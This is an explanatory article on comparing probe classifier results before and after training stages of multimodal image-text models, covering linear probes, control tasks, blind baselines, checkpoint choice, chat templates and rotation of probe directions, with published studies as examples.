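# Comparing probe results before and after fine-tuning in multimodal models, and the control datasets that make the comparison fair

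## Probes, training stages and what a comparison between them asks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. They use it to find out whether the activations carry some property of the input, such as the colour of an object in a photograph or which of two things is on the left. Multimodal models, which take in images and text together, go through several stages of training. To find out what one stage did, a researcher can run the same probe on two checkpoints, the weights saved before and after that stage. If a colour probe scores 70 percent before and 85 percent after, the stage may have taught the model something about colour. The 15-point gain could also come from the probe, the probing data, or an odd choice of "before" checkpoint, and a researcher can't tell which from the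 two scores alone.

### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked out the method on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points and leave the thing they measure as it was. A linear probe makes its prediction by

prediction = argmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, W is a matrix with one row for each possible answer, and b holds one extra number per answer. The sum gives every answer a score, and argmax picks the answer with the highest. Training the probe changes only W and b. The model stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not move however badly the probe does. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so the training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and two people who start from the same activations and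 labels should end up with practically the same probe. Ten years on the form has hardly changed: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give essentially the same equation.

Suppose the property is the shape of the largest object in a picture, and the possible answers are cube, sphere and cylinder. One item in the probing data pairs a picture of a big brown cube beside a small green cylinder with the caption "a large shiny object next to a small one". The caption leaves out the shape so that the probe can't get the answer from the text. The researcher runs the picture and caption through the frozen model, stops at a chosen layer, and averages the activations over all input positions to get a single vector. In UNITER-base, an image-text model from 2019, that vector has 768 numbers, according to *Revealing the Secrets of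 Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models*. W then has three rows of 768, and the whole probe has 2,307 adjustable numbers. With 1,000 picture-caption pairs, the researcher might fit the probe on 800 and test it on the other 200. If it predicts the right shape for 170 of those, its accuracy is 85 percent.

In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) used almost the same procedure on eight models. They paired each image from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, with a question instead of a caption ("The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?"). They also averaged over positions and held back 20 percent of the data for testing. However, their probe was a small nonlinear network with 512 hidden units, so their scores show what a somewhat more powerful probe can recover.

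A property's linear decodability at a given point in a model is how well a linear probe can predict the property from the activations there. Activations can also hold information that a linear probe can't use. Each block of a network computes its output from the previous block's output, so no block can hold more information about the image than the one before it. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99 percent at the raw pixels to 31 percent after the last block. The network had rearranged information already in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier could use. A training stage that raises a probe score may likewise have rearranged information the activations already held.

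A low score is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that either the property is missing or the probe is too simple to detect it. Neither a high nor a low score shows whether the model uses the property, because activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Two designs of model, and how developers train them

The published comparisons come from two generations of model. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers mostly probed joint image-text transformers. A transformer is a network built from attention layers, which let each position in the input (here, a word or a piece of an image) take in information from other positions. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) classifies these models by how they combine text and images. A single-stream model puts words and image features into one sequence and runs one transformer over it, so they mix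 from the first layer. A dual-stream model has a separate stack of layers for each modality, then connects the stacks through cross-attention, which passes information between text and image in both directions. UNITER (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) is single-stream. *LXMERT* (2019) describes a dual-stream model with a language encoder, an encoder for objects and their relations, and a cross-modality encoder on top.

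The parts were first trained separately. An object detector, typically Faster R-CNN, learned to find regions in an image and describe each by a vector, and the text side often came from BERT, a language model trained on text alone. Joint pre-training on image-text pairs then updated the transformer, while the detector normally stayed fixed. For UNITER, this stage used four datasets and four tasks: filling in masked words, filling in masked image regions, judging whether an image and a text belong together, and aligning words with regions. As Lis-Lab (2021), a computer science laboratory in Marseille, explains in its slides, the matching task trains one special position in the sequence to represent the whole pair. That position is therefore an obvious place for a probe. Finally, fine-tuning on a task such as answering questions about images updated the transformer again, along with a new output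 layer.

If the detector stayed fixed, any difference between the pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints must come from how the model uses the image features, since the features themselves are the same. Farah (2021), in *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage*, slides on probing UNITER and LXMERT, hypothesizes that the detector limits these models' multimodal abilities. Not every model of the period used a detector. *A Survey of Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (2022) lists ALBEF, from 2021, as using a vision transformer instead.

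Most current models attach an image encoder to a language model that has already been trained. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, one for each small patch. A connector, often a two-layer network, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model processes them in the same sequence as the text. In ZAYA1-VL-8B the connector also merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, so the language model receives a quarter as many. A probe can go before the connector, just after it, or at any layer of the language model, and a training stage may change the activations at one of these places but not at another.

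Developers first pre-train the encoder and the language model separately. The next stages are connector alignment, usually on images with captions, and instruction tuning, on examples that pair an image and an instruction with a target answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, may follow. Some developers also add a long mid-training run on image-text pairs; *V-GIFT* (2026) calls the one in OneVision-1.5 "stage 1.5".

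| Stage | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pre-training | Updated, on images | Does not exist yet | Updated, on text |
| Connector alignment | Usually frozen | Updated | Usually frozen |
| Mid-training (some recipes) | Updated | Updated | Updated |
| Instruction tuning | Updated or frozen | Updated | Updated |
| Reinforcement learning | Depends on the recipe | Depends on the recipe | Usually updated |

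Individual recipes differ considerably from this. *ConvCue* (2026) trains the vision encoder during the alignment stage and keeps the language model frozen. *StepX-Edge* (2026) trains the full language model at that stage and freezes the main body of the encoder. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) skips the alignment stage and trains a randomly initialized connector together with the language model during instruction tuning. *V-GIFT* notes that OneVision-1.5 updates the whole model during instruction tuning, while LLaVA, an influential open model, updates only the connector and the language model.

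So "alignment made position easier to decode" means little unless the researcher also says which weights changed and where the probe was placed. A probe inside ConvCue's original vision encoder could detect changes from the alignment stage. A probe inside the main body of StepX-Edge's encoder would score the same before and after alignment, whatever the model as a whole had learned.

Training stages also differ in size. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 16.81 billion tokens (the small units into which models split their input) for supervised fine-tuning, about 2,800 times the 6 million for the reinforcement learning that followed.

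### What "pre-trained" can mean

With this many stages, "pre-trained" can refer to several checkpoints. One is a language model that has never received an image as input and has no connector, so a researcher can probe it with captions but not with images.

"Before fine-tuning" can also mean "before instruction tuning", as it does in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026). At that point, the language model in a LLaVA model still has exactly the weights it had after its text training, because alignment trained only the connector. In OneVision-1.5, which Palacios and colleagues also study, mid-training updates the entire model, so the language model has already learned from many images before instruction tuning starts.

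*Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?* (Salin, Farah and colleagues, 2022) compares pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of the older joint transformers. The pre-trained versions have already completed joint image-text training, so the comparison tests the effect of fine-tuning on a particular task. If that fine-tuning does not improve a colour probe's results, joint pre-training may still have supplied everything the probe found.

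Developers' own labels are not much help, because they use "pretraining" for different kinds of training. In *LLaVA-CKD* (2026), "Pretraining" is a step that trains only the connector. In *GroundAnything* (2026), "Pretrain 1" is a three-stage run of more than 700 billion tokens, and its last stage already includes instruction-following data. Shapourian and colleagues also mention a recent alternative, native multimodal pre-training, in which developers introduce images early in the language model's own pre-training, so no finished text-only model exists to serve as the "before".

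### What goes into a probe score

Even when both checkpoints are specified exactly, a probe's score depends on several factors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing data. A slightly different breakdown is more useful for comparing training stages, in which the score depends on what the representation contains, what the probe can learn by itself, which cues in the dataset reveal the labels, and how the labels are distributed.

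If 70 percent of the objects in the probing data are red, a probe that predicts "red" for every input has 70 percent accuracy.

Datasets can give answers away in various ways. In *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, Dahlgren Lindström describes a task in which the probe must recognise implausible captions, such as "A young wad holding an umbrella touching the horn of a cow." This caption is implausible even without the picture, so a probe could score highly on such a task even if the model has extracted nothing from the image.

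In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of ELMo, a text model. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with each word. A linear probe still reached 71.2 percent accuracy.

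The remainder comes from the representation, but training does not account for all of it. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit classifier, its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

If the unwanted parts are the same in both scores, subtracting one score from the other removes them, and the raw change in score tracks the stage effect, which is the change in the representation that the training stage caused. The label distribution stays the same as long as both probes use the same data, but the other parts may not, because a stage can change how the representation, the probe and the dataset interact. For example, fine-tuning might make the individual words of a caption easier to distinguish in the activations, which would make it easier to train the same probe to memorise which words go with which answer. Similarly, in a colour probe on pictures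 of fruit, a stage that makes the word "banana" easier to decode will raise the colour score, because bananas are usually yellow, even if the model's handling of the image has not changed.

Hewitt and Liang report an example of this between two layers of ELMo rather than two checkpoints. A linear probe for parts of speech did slightly better on the first layer than on the second, with 97.2 percent accuracy against 96.6. But it also did better on the first layer when trained on random labels, by about six points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead may come from easier access to the identity of each word, which would leave little reason to call it the better representation of grammar. Comparing training stages by raw accuracy alone risks the same mistake, and people are probably less likely to check for it when the gap is larger than 0.6 points.

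Researchers use separate checks for separate parts of the mixture. A control dataset is probing data designed so that known shortcuts, such as the usual colour of bananas, no longer predict the label. (Belinkov uses the same term for altered training data for the original model, in which the probed property has the same value in every example.) A control task keeps the inputs but assigns the labels at random, as Hewitt and Liang did, to measure what the probe can learn by itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A blind baseline is the score that remains when the researcher removes or replaces the image or the text. Farah's procedure, which trains linear probes on both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned checkpoint, includes a blind baseline that uses mismatched pairs, in which the text describes a different image from the one the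 model receives.

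## The first comparisons, 2020 to 2022

UNITER and LXMERT set new records on tasks such as answering questions about images, but their scores did not show how much the models relied on the image versus the text. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of probing tasks called VALUE to measure this.

### Attention to text and to images

One of their measurements used attention weights. In each attention head, a position in the sequence divides a total weight of one among the positions it takes information from. UNITER-base has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For every head j, Cao and colleagues added up the weight that the position representing the whole image-text pair gave to one modality M:

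I(M, j) = Σ α(i, j), over all positions i that belong to M

Here α(i, j) is the weight on position i in head j. They averaged the result over photographs and captions from Flickr30k Entities, a dataset in which people linked phrases in each caption to regions of the image. Text received more weight than images, most clearly in the middle layers.

An untrained UNITER with random weights showed the opposite pattern. According to the paper's supplement, *Revealing the Secrets of Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models*, its average attention weight was 0.66 on the image and 0.28 on the text, probably because an input usually has more image regions than words. So training moved attention towards text, but the comparison can't separate the effect of joint pre-training from that of BERT's earlier text-only training, because UNITER starts from BERT's weights. A copy with BERT's weights and no joint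 pre-training would have been a better "before" checkpoint than a random one.

Cao and colleagues conclude that text dominates in both single-stream and dual-stream models, but they could take this measurement only on UNITER, because the corresponding position in LXMERT never attends to text and image at the same time. *TraVLR* (2021) offers some support for their conclusion about LXMERT. It introduces a dataset of reasoning tasks that present a scene as an image, a caption or both. It reports a bias towards text in both designs, including in LXMERT, even though LXMERT generally scored lower on captions than on images.

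### The same probe with the wrong caption

VALUE also trained classifiers on activations. In one task, the probe received the activations of two image regions and had to name the relation between them, such as "wearing", "holds" or "on". Random guessing gives 3.3 percent. The images came from Visual Genome, a dataset with several short captions per image, each describing one region. Cao and colleagues tested the object detector's original features, then the activations at each layer, once with a related caption and once with an unrelated one. These are the accuracies in percent:

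| Where the probe was placed | Related caption | Mismatched caption |
|---|---|---|
| Detector features | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| UNITER, layer 1 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| UNITER, layer 11 | 56.6 | 36.7 |
| LXMERT, layer 5 | 36.5 | 36.4 |
| LXMERT, layer 6 | 67.8 | 13.2 |
| LXMERT, layer 10 | 69.7 | 12.1 |

UNITER's best layer beats the detector features by 20 points when the caption is related to the image, but no layer beats them by more than 1.3 points when the caption is mismatched. A related caption such as "man wearing a hat" names the relation, so most of the gain probably comes from words that attention carried into the image positions. Without the mismatched-caption results, a reader might have concluded that pre-training taught UNITER to recognise relations in pictures.

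LXMERT's first five image layers do not receive the text, so the caption makes no difference there. Once cross-attention begins at layer 6, a mismatched caption lowers accuracy far below that of the detector features. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's image positions must incorporate the text even when it is irrelevant, whereas UNITER's can leave it out. When the probe only had to decide whether two regions were related, the caption made no difference for LXMERT, whose accuracy at layer 6 was 87.0 percent with either kind, but UNITER's accuracy at layer 10 fell from 86.4 percent with a related caption to 74.2 percent with a mismatched one.

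The probe was more powerful than the linear one described earlier. It multiplied each region's vector by a separate 768-by-768 matrix and combined the two results before the final linear step, which gave it about 1.2 million trainable parameters. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from what the probe could learn by itself.

In another task, the probe had to classify the link between a phrase and an image region into categories such as "people", "clothing" and "animals". It reached about 93 percent at the first layer of both models, but Cao and colleagues warn that a phrase such as "A guard with a white hat" can reveal the answer without the picture. When they used attention weights instead of activations as the probe's input, pre-training lowered LXMERT's score on this task from 66.0 percent with random weights to 54.5 percent.

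VALUE comes closest to comparing training stages in a set of nine language tasks, where UNITER scored between 3.4 and 16.6 points below BERT on every task. The largest gap was in detecting whether two clauses joined by a conjunction had been swapped (62.1 percent against 78.7). Since UNITER starts from BERT's weights, joint pre-training may have made some grammatical information harder to decode. But UNITER could also have scored lower because these tasks gave it text without images, unlike its joint pre-training.

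Cao and colleagues proposed using their probes on intermediate checkpoints during pre-training, as a quicker check than fine-tuning. They did not do this themselves.

### Removing the image or the text

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) removed part of a model's input and measured how much worse the model performed on its pre-training tasks. They didn't use probes because a probe adds learned parameters of its own, and they considered attention weights hard to interpret.

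The five models tested, including UNITER and LXMERT, were versions from the controlled study in *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*. All five started from BERT and trained on Conceptual Captions for ten passes, so differences between them could not come from the pre-training data.

The test set had 1,000 images with five captions each. In one task, the model filled in a masked phrase, such as "girl", given the whole image, the image without the regions that showed the girl, or no image. Frank and colleagues removed a region by replacing its features with the average over the dataset, which resembles normal input but carries no information about the picture. In the other task, the model predicted the category of a masked object, given the full caption, the caption without the phrase for that object, or no caption.

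Removing the image made word prediction up to 25 percent worse. Removing the caption made object prediction only 1 to 10 percent worse, and removing just the relevant phrase made it 0.5 to 3 percent worse. These effects were small but statistically significant. Each model's result was averaged over ten training runs with different random starts, and for most models the results barely differed between runs.

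Frank and colleagues also included a control that is useful for comparing training stages. Plain BERT had a loss of 7.44 bits on the masked phrases (lower is better). They then trained BERT further on the text of Conceptual Captions, without the images, for as many word-prediction updates as the multimodal models had received, and its loss fell to 5.39 bits. The multimodal models' loss was below 5.39 bits when they had the image and above it when they didn't. A researcher who compared them only with plain BERT would have credited the images with about two bits of improvement that came from training on caption text.

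Frank and colleagues present their result as further evidence of the imbalance that VALUE had found, but the two studies disagree about its direction. Cao and colleagues inferred from the attention weights that text positions take in little visual information. Frank and colleagues found that word prediction depends heavily on the image, while object prediction hardly depends on the text.

The attention weights are weaker evidence here. In UNITER, the weight from a phrase about a person to the matching image region averaged 0.060, compared with 0.165 in the other direction. But a word usually has to divide its attention among more regions than a region does among words, and randomly chosen pairs show a similar imbalance, at 0.035 and 0.106. Matching pairs therefore got about 1.7 times the weight of random ones from text to image, and 1.6 times from image to text. Text could also dominate the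 attention of UNITER's summary position while images still matter a great deal, because the activations at the text positions may already contain visual information.

Frank and colleagues tried to find out why the captions helped so little with objects. Changing the starting weights, the training objective or the masking of overlapping regions made no real difference. They then checked the object labels, which came from the detector, against the nouns people had used. The detector's first choice matched only 38 percent of the time. Captions would be of little use for predicting labels that noisy, so the models may never have learned to use them. That would fit their finding that captions still hardly helped when the models were tested on the human labels. Confirming the explanation would require training a model on clean labels, which Frank and colleagues did not do.

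### Before and after fine-tuning

Salin, Ayache and Favre in Marseille had advertised a student project on a related question in LIS's *Internship* (2020). They asked whether simple pre-training tasks, such as predicting masked inputs, lead models to represent high-level properties of images and text, and planned to use linear probes, borrowed from research on text models. The notice concerned pre-trained models, but by the time Farah presented results from the internship in 2021, the project compared them with fine-tuned ones.

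Salin and colleagues published the full study in 2022. It covers UNITER, LXMERT and ViLT, which works directly on image patches and has no object detector. They wanted to know what each model had learned or forgotten between pre-training and fine-tuning.

They probed at three levels: vision, language and the combination of the two. The reference models were BERT, which was trained only on text, and two image models, ResNet and ViT (a vision transformer). According to the slides, a joint model that scores below BERT on a language task, for instance, has less linearly decodable information about language than BERT does. UNITER did best overall on language and ViLT on vision. ViLT's result fits Farah's suspicion that the object detector limits UNITER and LXMERT, although ViLT differs from them in other ways too.

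Multimodal tasks need a different kind of reference, since no model of text or images alone should be able to solve them. Farah's procedure uses mismatched image-caption pairs as that reference. Suppose a probe must identify the bigger of two objects, and the caption mentions a mouse and an elephant. If the probe does just as well when the picture shows something else, the caption alone was enough. According to the abstract, Salin and colleagues designed new datasets to limit models' reliance on such biases as much as possible. A later section covers how to build datasets of this kind.

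The abstract reports different results for different properties:

- **Colour.** The models could combine text and image to identify colours. In this task, the probe had to predict a colour word missing from the caption.
- **Position and size.** The models seemed to rely on biases in the text instead of the image.
- **Adversarial captions.** The models could detect fine-grained differences between an image and a caption with a slightly different meaning.

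The last two results are compatible, because a model can detect that a caption names the wrong animal without being able to identify the animal's location or size from the picture. The slides, which name only UNITER and LXMERT, similarly conclude that, overall, both models extract multimodal knowledge about certain concepts but rely much more on language than on vision.

The abstract also states that fine-tuning a model on multimodal tasks "does not necessarily improve its multimodal ability." The evidence comes from comparing probe scores before and after fine-tuning, the procedure in Farah's slides. Fine-tuning did not reliably raise the multimodal scores.

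A single model and task where the probe's score failed to rise would be enough to support "not necessarily", and the phrase allows for other cases where fine-tuning helped. The fine-tuned models may still have improved at the tasks they were trained on. A model can get better at answering questions by learning which answers are common, or by making better use of information already in its activations, and neither has to change a probe's score for colour or position.

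The fine-tuning data may also affect the results. Farah concluded that multimodal performance depends strongly on the training set. If few training questions require the model to compare sizes in the picture, fine-tuning is unlikely to improve that ability much. A flat score for size would then reflect those questions more than multimodal fine-tuning in general.

### What the designs left open

None of these studies followed a model through training. Cao and colleagues and Frank and colleagues studied models that had finished pre-training. Salin and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, but two checkpoints can't show whether an ability improved early in fine-tuning and then declined. Frank and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that chance has little effect on the results of pre-training, at least on their measure, but it could have more effect on fine-tuning.

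The models in VALUE and in the Marseille study also differed in their pre-training data. LXMERT's pre-training included questions about images, so fine-tuning it on question answering partly repeats an earlier stage, while for UNITER the task is new. *TraVLR* found that pre-training explained more of the difference between models than architecture did, and Salin (2023), in *Towards a better Understanding of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, still described comparisons as difficult because developers pre-train their models differently. In Salin's samples from two datasets, the median image had four objects in MS COCO, which people captioned by hand, and one in LAION, which developers collected automatically from the web. A model trained mostly on pictures of single objects has little opportunity to learn relative position or size.

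Finally, the linear probes were not paired with a causal test. Frank and colleagues intervened on the input, so their results show that a prediction depends on the image, but not which information inside the model it depends on. To test whether a model uses colour, for example, a researcher would have to change the colour information in its activations and see whether its answers change. Two checkpoints with the same colour score could differ in how much they use colour to answer, and the score alone would not show this.

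## Choosing the checkpoints and keeping the measurement the same

A change in probe score is evidence about a training stage only if nothing else differs between the two measurements. Published models rarely come in pairs that differ by only one training stage, and it is easy to change the measurement without noticing.

### Checkpoints one stage apart

Li, Xie and colleagues (*Localization vs. Semantics*, 2022) asked whether learning from language improves how a model represents images. They probed three models trained on images and text (CLIP, OFA and FLAVA) and two trained on images alone (MAE and MoCo v3). The image-text models were better at naming objects, with 51.5 to 57.1 percent accuracy against 47.8 and 49.5 percent for the image-only models. MAE did best on the three tasks that depend on where things are: detecting objects, outlining them, and outlining their parts.

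Besides language, the models differed in training data and objective. CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs, FLAVA on 70 million, and OFA on 20 million plus other data, while MAE and MoCo v3 trained only on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images. CLIP and MoCo v3 learned to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and the other three mostly learned to predict parts of their data. On outlining object parts, CLIP (40.6) scored almost the same as MoCo v3 (40.1) and far above OFA (33.1), so the objective may matter more than language on this task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not matched in data, architecture or objective, and say they lacked the computing power to retrain them.

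Retraining models on the same data can greatly change how they compare. LXMERT clearly had the best published scores of its generation for answering questions about images. In *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, the gaps between LXMERT and two other models narrowed once all three had trained on the same captions.

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes much closer to isolating a stage. They probed the large version of OFA as pre-trained, after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification, and after fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images. (The metrics differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable.)

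| Probing task | Pre-trained | After ImageNet | After VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object names | 52.3 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Attributes | 62.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Object detection | 21.2 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Outlining objects | 16.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Outlining parts | 32.0 | 27.6 | 28.3 |

They conclude that fine-tuning discards information the new task doesn't need, and that fine-tuning on VQAv2 does much less damage than fine-tuning on ImageNet. The second claim is overstated, because the two fine-tuned versions of OFA score less than a point apart on four of the five tasks. The largest losses from ImageNet fine-tuning are in MAE, whose part-outlining score fell from 42.3 to 35.6, but there is no version of MAE fine-tuned on VQAv2 to compare.

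Some developers release a checkpoint after every training stage. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used several from OLMo-2-1B, a small text model, in a three-way task about the state of the evidence a model has been given. It reports a probe accuracy of 0.75 for the base model, 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.77 after preference optimization, and 0.78 for the final version. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see the three-point gain but not that two of those points came with supervised fine-tuning.

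Without intermediate checkpoints, a comparison can only support a broader claim. For example, LLaVA-Next 7B, the model studied in *Line of Sight* (2025), was built from the text-only model Vicuna 7B. A comparison of the two models measures the combined effect of all the changes between them, including the addition of an image encoder and connector, and is only possible with text inputs.

When Frank and colleagues pre-trained UNITER on images before joint training, it ended up better at predicting masked objects. But even when a comparison isolates one training stage in this way, the same stage can have a different effect on a model with a different training history.

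### The same measurement at both checkpoints

Everything about the measurement should stay fixed: the inputs, prompt template, layer, token position, pooling (how several activations become one vector), and effort put into training the probe.

The same images can suit one model better than the other. Li and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. OFA's base version was pre-trained at 384 pixels and its large version at 480. The large version did worse than the base on four of the five tasks, which they attribute to the wider gap between its pre-training and probing sizes. The larger MAE did better than the smaller one on all five. If a training stage raises the image resolution, both checkpoints are worth running at both resolutions.

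Chat templates are a more common problem. Instruction tuning usually wraps each message in a template, a fixed frame of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. If a probe reads the last position of the input, adding a template moves it from the last word of the caption to a marker.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that the token position a probe reads can matter a great deal. In a typical language model, each position takes in information only from earlier positions, so a text can influence the answer only through the positions after it. Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints of text models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. From the middle layers on, swapping the positions after the text carried over the change in the models' judgments, but swapping the positions of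 the text itself did not. A probe on the template markers after the text could therefore show a large difference between checkpoints while a probe on the text's own words shows almost none.

Averaging over positions doesn't avoid the problem. If a probe averages the last eight positions and the template adds five markers at the end, only three words are left in the average. Larger images can also reduce the words' share. If an image takes up 576 positions and the text 24, words make up 4 percent of an average over all positions. If a stage doubles the width and height of the images, each takes up 2,304 positions, and the words' share drops to about 1 percent.

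Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gave every model the same raw text, with no template. The drawback is that the instruction-tuned models ran outside the format they were trained on. A fuller design tests both checkpoints with and without the template. If the template also raises the score of the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, that part of the gain doesn't come from fine-tuning.

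A summary position, such as the one at the start of BERT's input, needs similar care. In some fine-tuning tasks, the model predicts from that position alone, while in others it uses every word. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, found that BERT's word representations changed more when the task used every word. A researcher who probes the summary position before fine-tuning and an average of the words afterwards can't separate this effect from that of the switch in pooling.

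The safest option is to report results for every layer. Picking each checkpoint's best layer by test score lets chance inflate the results, especially for the checkpoint with noisier scores. Tsatsos chose layers using training data only, then repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model family and got much the same result.

The two probes also need the same training examples, the same test split and the same search for good settings. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, trained new probes on both checkpoints, searched the same range of settings for each, and averaged five runs with the best settings. Identical settings can still have different effects on the two checkpoints, because many probes include a penalty on large weights. If a training stage makes the activations larger, the probe can use smaller weights and the penalty matters less.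 To correct for this, Tsatsos rescaled each activation dimension to the same spread before training the probe.

### A new probe or the old one

A researcher can train a new probe at the second checkpoint or reuse the one from the first. A new probe tests whether the property is still linearly decodable. The old probe tests whether the model still encodes it in the same direction, meaning that the same weighted sum of activations still separates the answers.

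A model with only two activations, x and y, is enough to show how the results can disagree. At the old checkpoint, suppose that red objects are scattered around the point (2, 0) and blue objects around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that answers "red" whenever x is above zero is right 97.7 percent of the time. Now suppose a training stage rotates everything by an angle θ. The centres move to (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ) and the point opposite. The old probe still uses only x, so its accuracy becomes

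accuracy = Φ(2 cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A new probe can simply turn with the data.

| Rotation | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 180° | 2.3% | 97.7% |

At 90 degrees the old probe is guessing, although the colours are as easy to tell apart as before.

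Zhao and colleagues found something close to this in BERT. Their probes identified the semantic class of a word in context, such as whether "Apple" is an organization or a food. At layer 11, the probes scored 0.835 out of 1 on the pre-trained model. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the old probes scored 0.072, but new ones scored 0.735. Someone using only the old probes would have concluded that fine-tuning had wiped out the information, when most of it was still there.

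Tsatsos found much less disruption. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

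If the data formed round clouds, as in the example above, an old probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the classes. For the distilled models, that predicts 82 to 86 percent, but the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions the probe ignores. The angle is therefore a poor substitute for running the old probe. We also learn little about the property itself from the angle, because directions built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

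The size of the rotation varies a lot between training runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of Olmo, a family of text models. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees). The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and the final reasoning stage had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, so nearly all the rotation happened during supervised fine-tuning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), however, a reinforcement learning stage rotated the direction by more than 60 degrees on average (a cosine of roughly 0.45), and the property stayed decodable. Tsatsos left reinforcement learning out of his main study because the checkpoints he tried had barely changed.

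Two probes trained on different samples from the same checkpoint won't point in exactly the same direction, so part of any angle measured between checkpoints is noise. Training such a pair first gives a baseline for that noise.

An old probe can also fail without any rotation. If a stage adds 3 to every x in the example, the red objects centre on 5 and the blue ones on 1. The old probe's accuracy then falls to 58 percent because it classifies most blue objects as red, but its AUC doesn't change. Reporting AUC, or refitting only the probe's constant term, distinguishes a shift like this from a change of direction.

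Applying a probe trained on one checkpoint to another makes sense only if both checkpoints descend from the same weights. CLIP and MAE, for example, were trained separately, so the 300th activation in one does not correspond to the 300th in the other.

### Controls for the stage itself

Even a perfectly matched comparison shows only that the score changed over the fine-tuning stage. Any additional training might have produced the same change, or the change might have come from an ingredient unrelated to the stage's purpose. To check, researchers can run an alternative stage without the ingredient being tested.

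Equal further pre-training is the most useful alternative. Frank and colleagues' additional text-only training of BERT was a control of this kind. Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*, did something similar for X-VLM, which extends the earlier model ALBEF with data on the locations of objects and new training objectives that use those locations. They rebuilt both models and trained them under the same conditions. ALBEF ranked the right image for a caption first 45.7 percent of the time. The figure was 45.8 percent with the additional data and the old objectives, and 48.6 percent with the additional data and the new objectives. A reader who compared only the two complete models could easily have attributed the improvement to the data.

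Laubrock changed an even smaller part of the training stage. He fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI-written news texts. The examples improved the models' answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where the models tended to judge human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Probe results at the text positions hardly changed. Since the two runs shared everything else, any difference beyond chance variation must come from the 2,000 examples.

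Another option is to fine-tune on shuffled labels. The model receives the same inputs and the same number of updates, but can learn nothing about how inputs relate to answers. This differs from a control task, which shuffles only the probe's labels. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) reports a shuffled-label control for a three-way task about how two concepts are related. BERT stayed near the chance level of one third, and its activations did not form the clusters that appeared with real labels. But a model that memorizes shuffled labels may lose information it had before, which would make the real fine-tuning stage look better by comparison.

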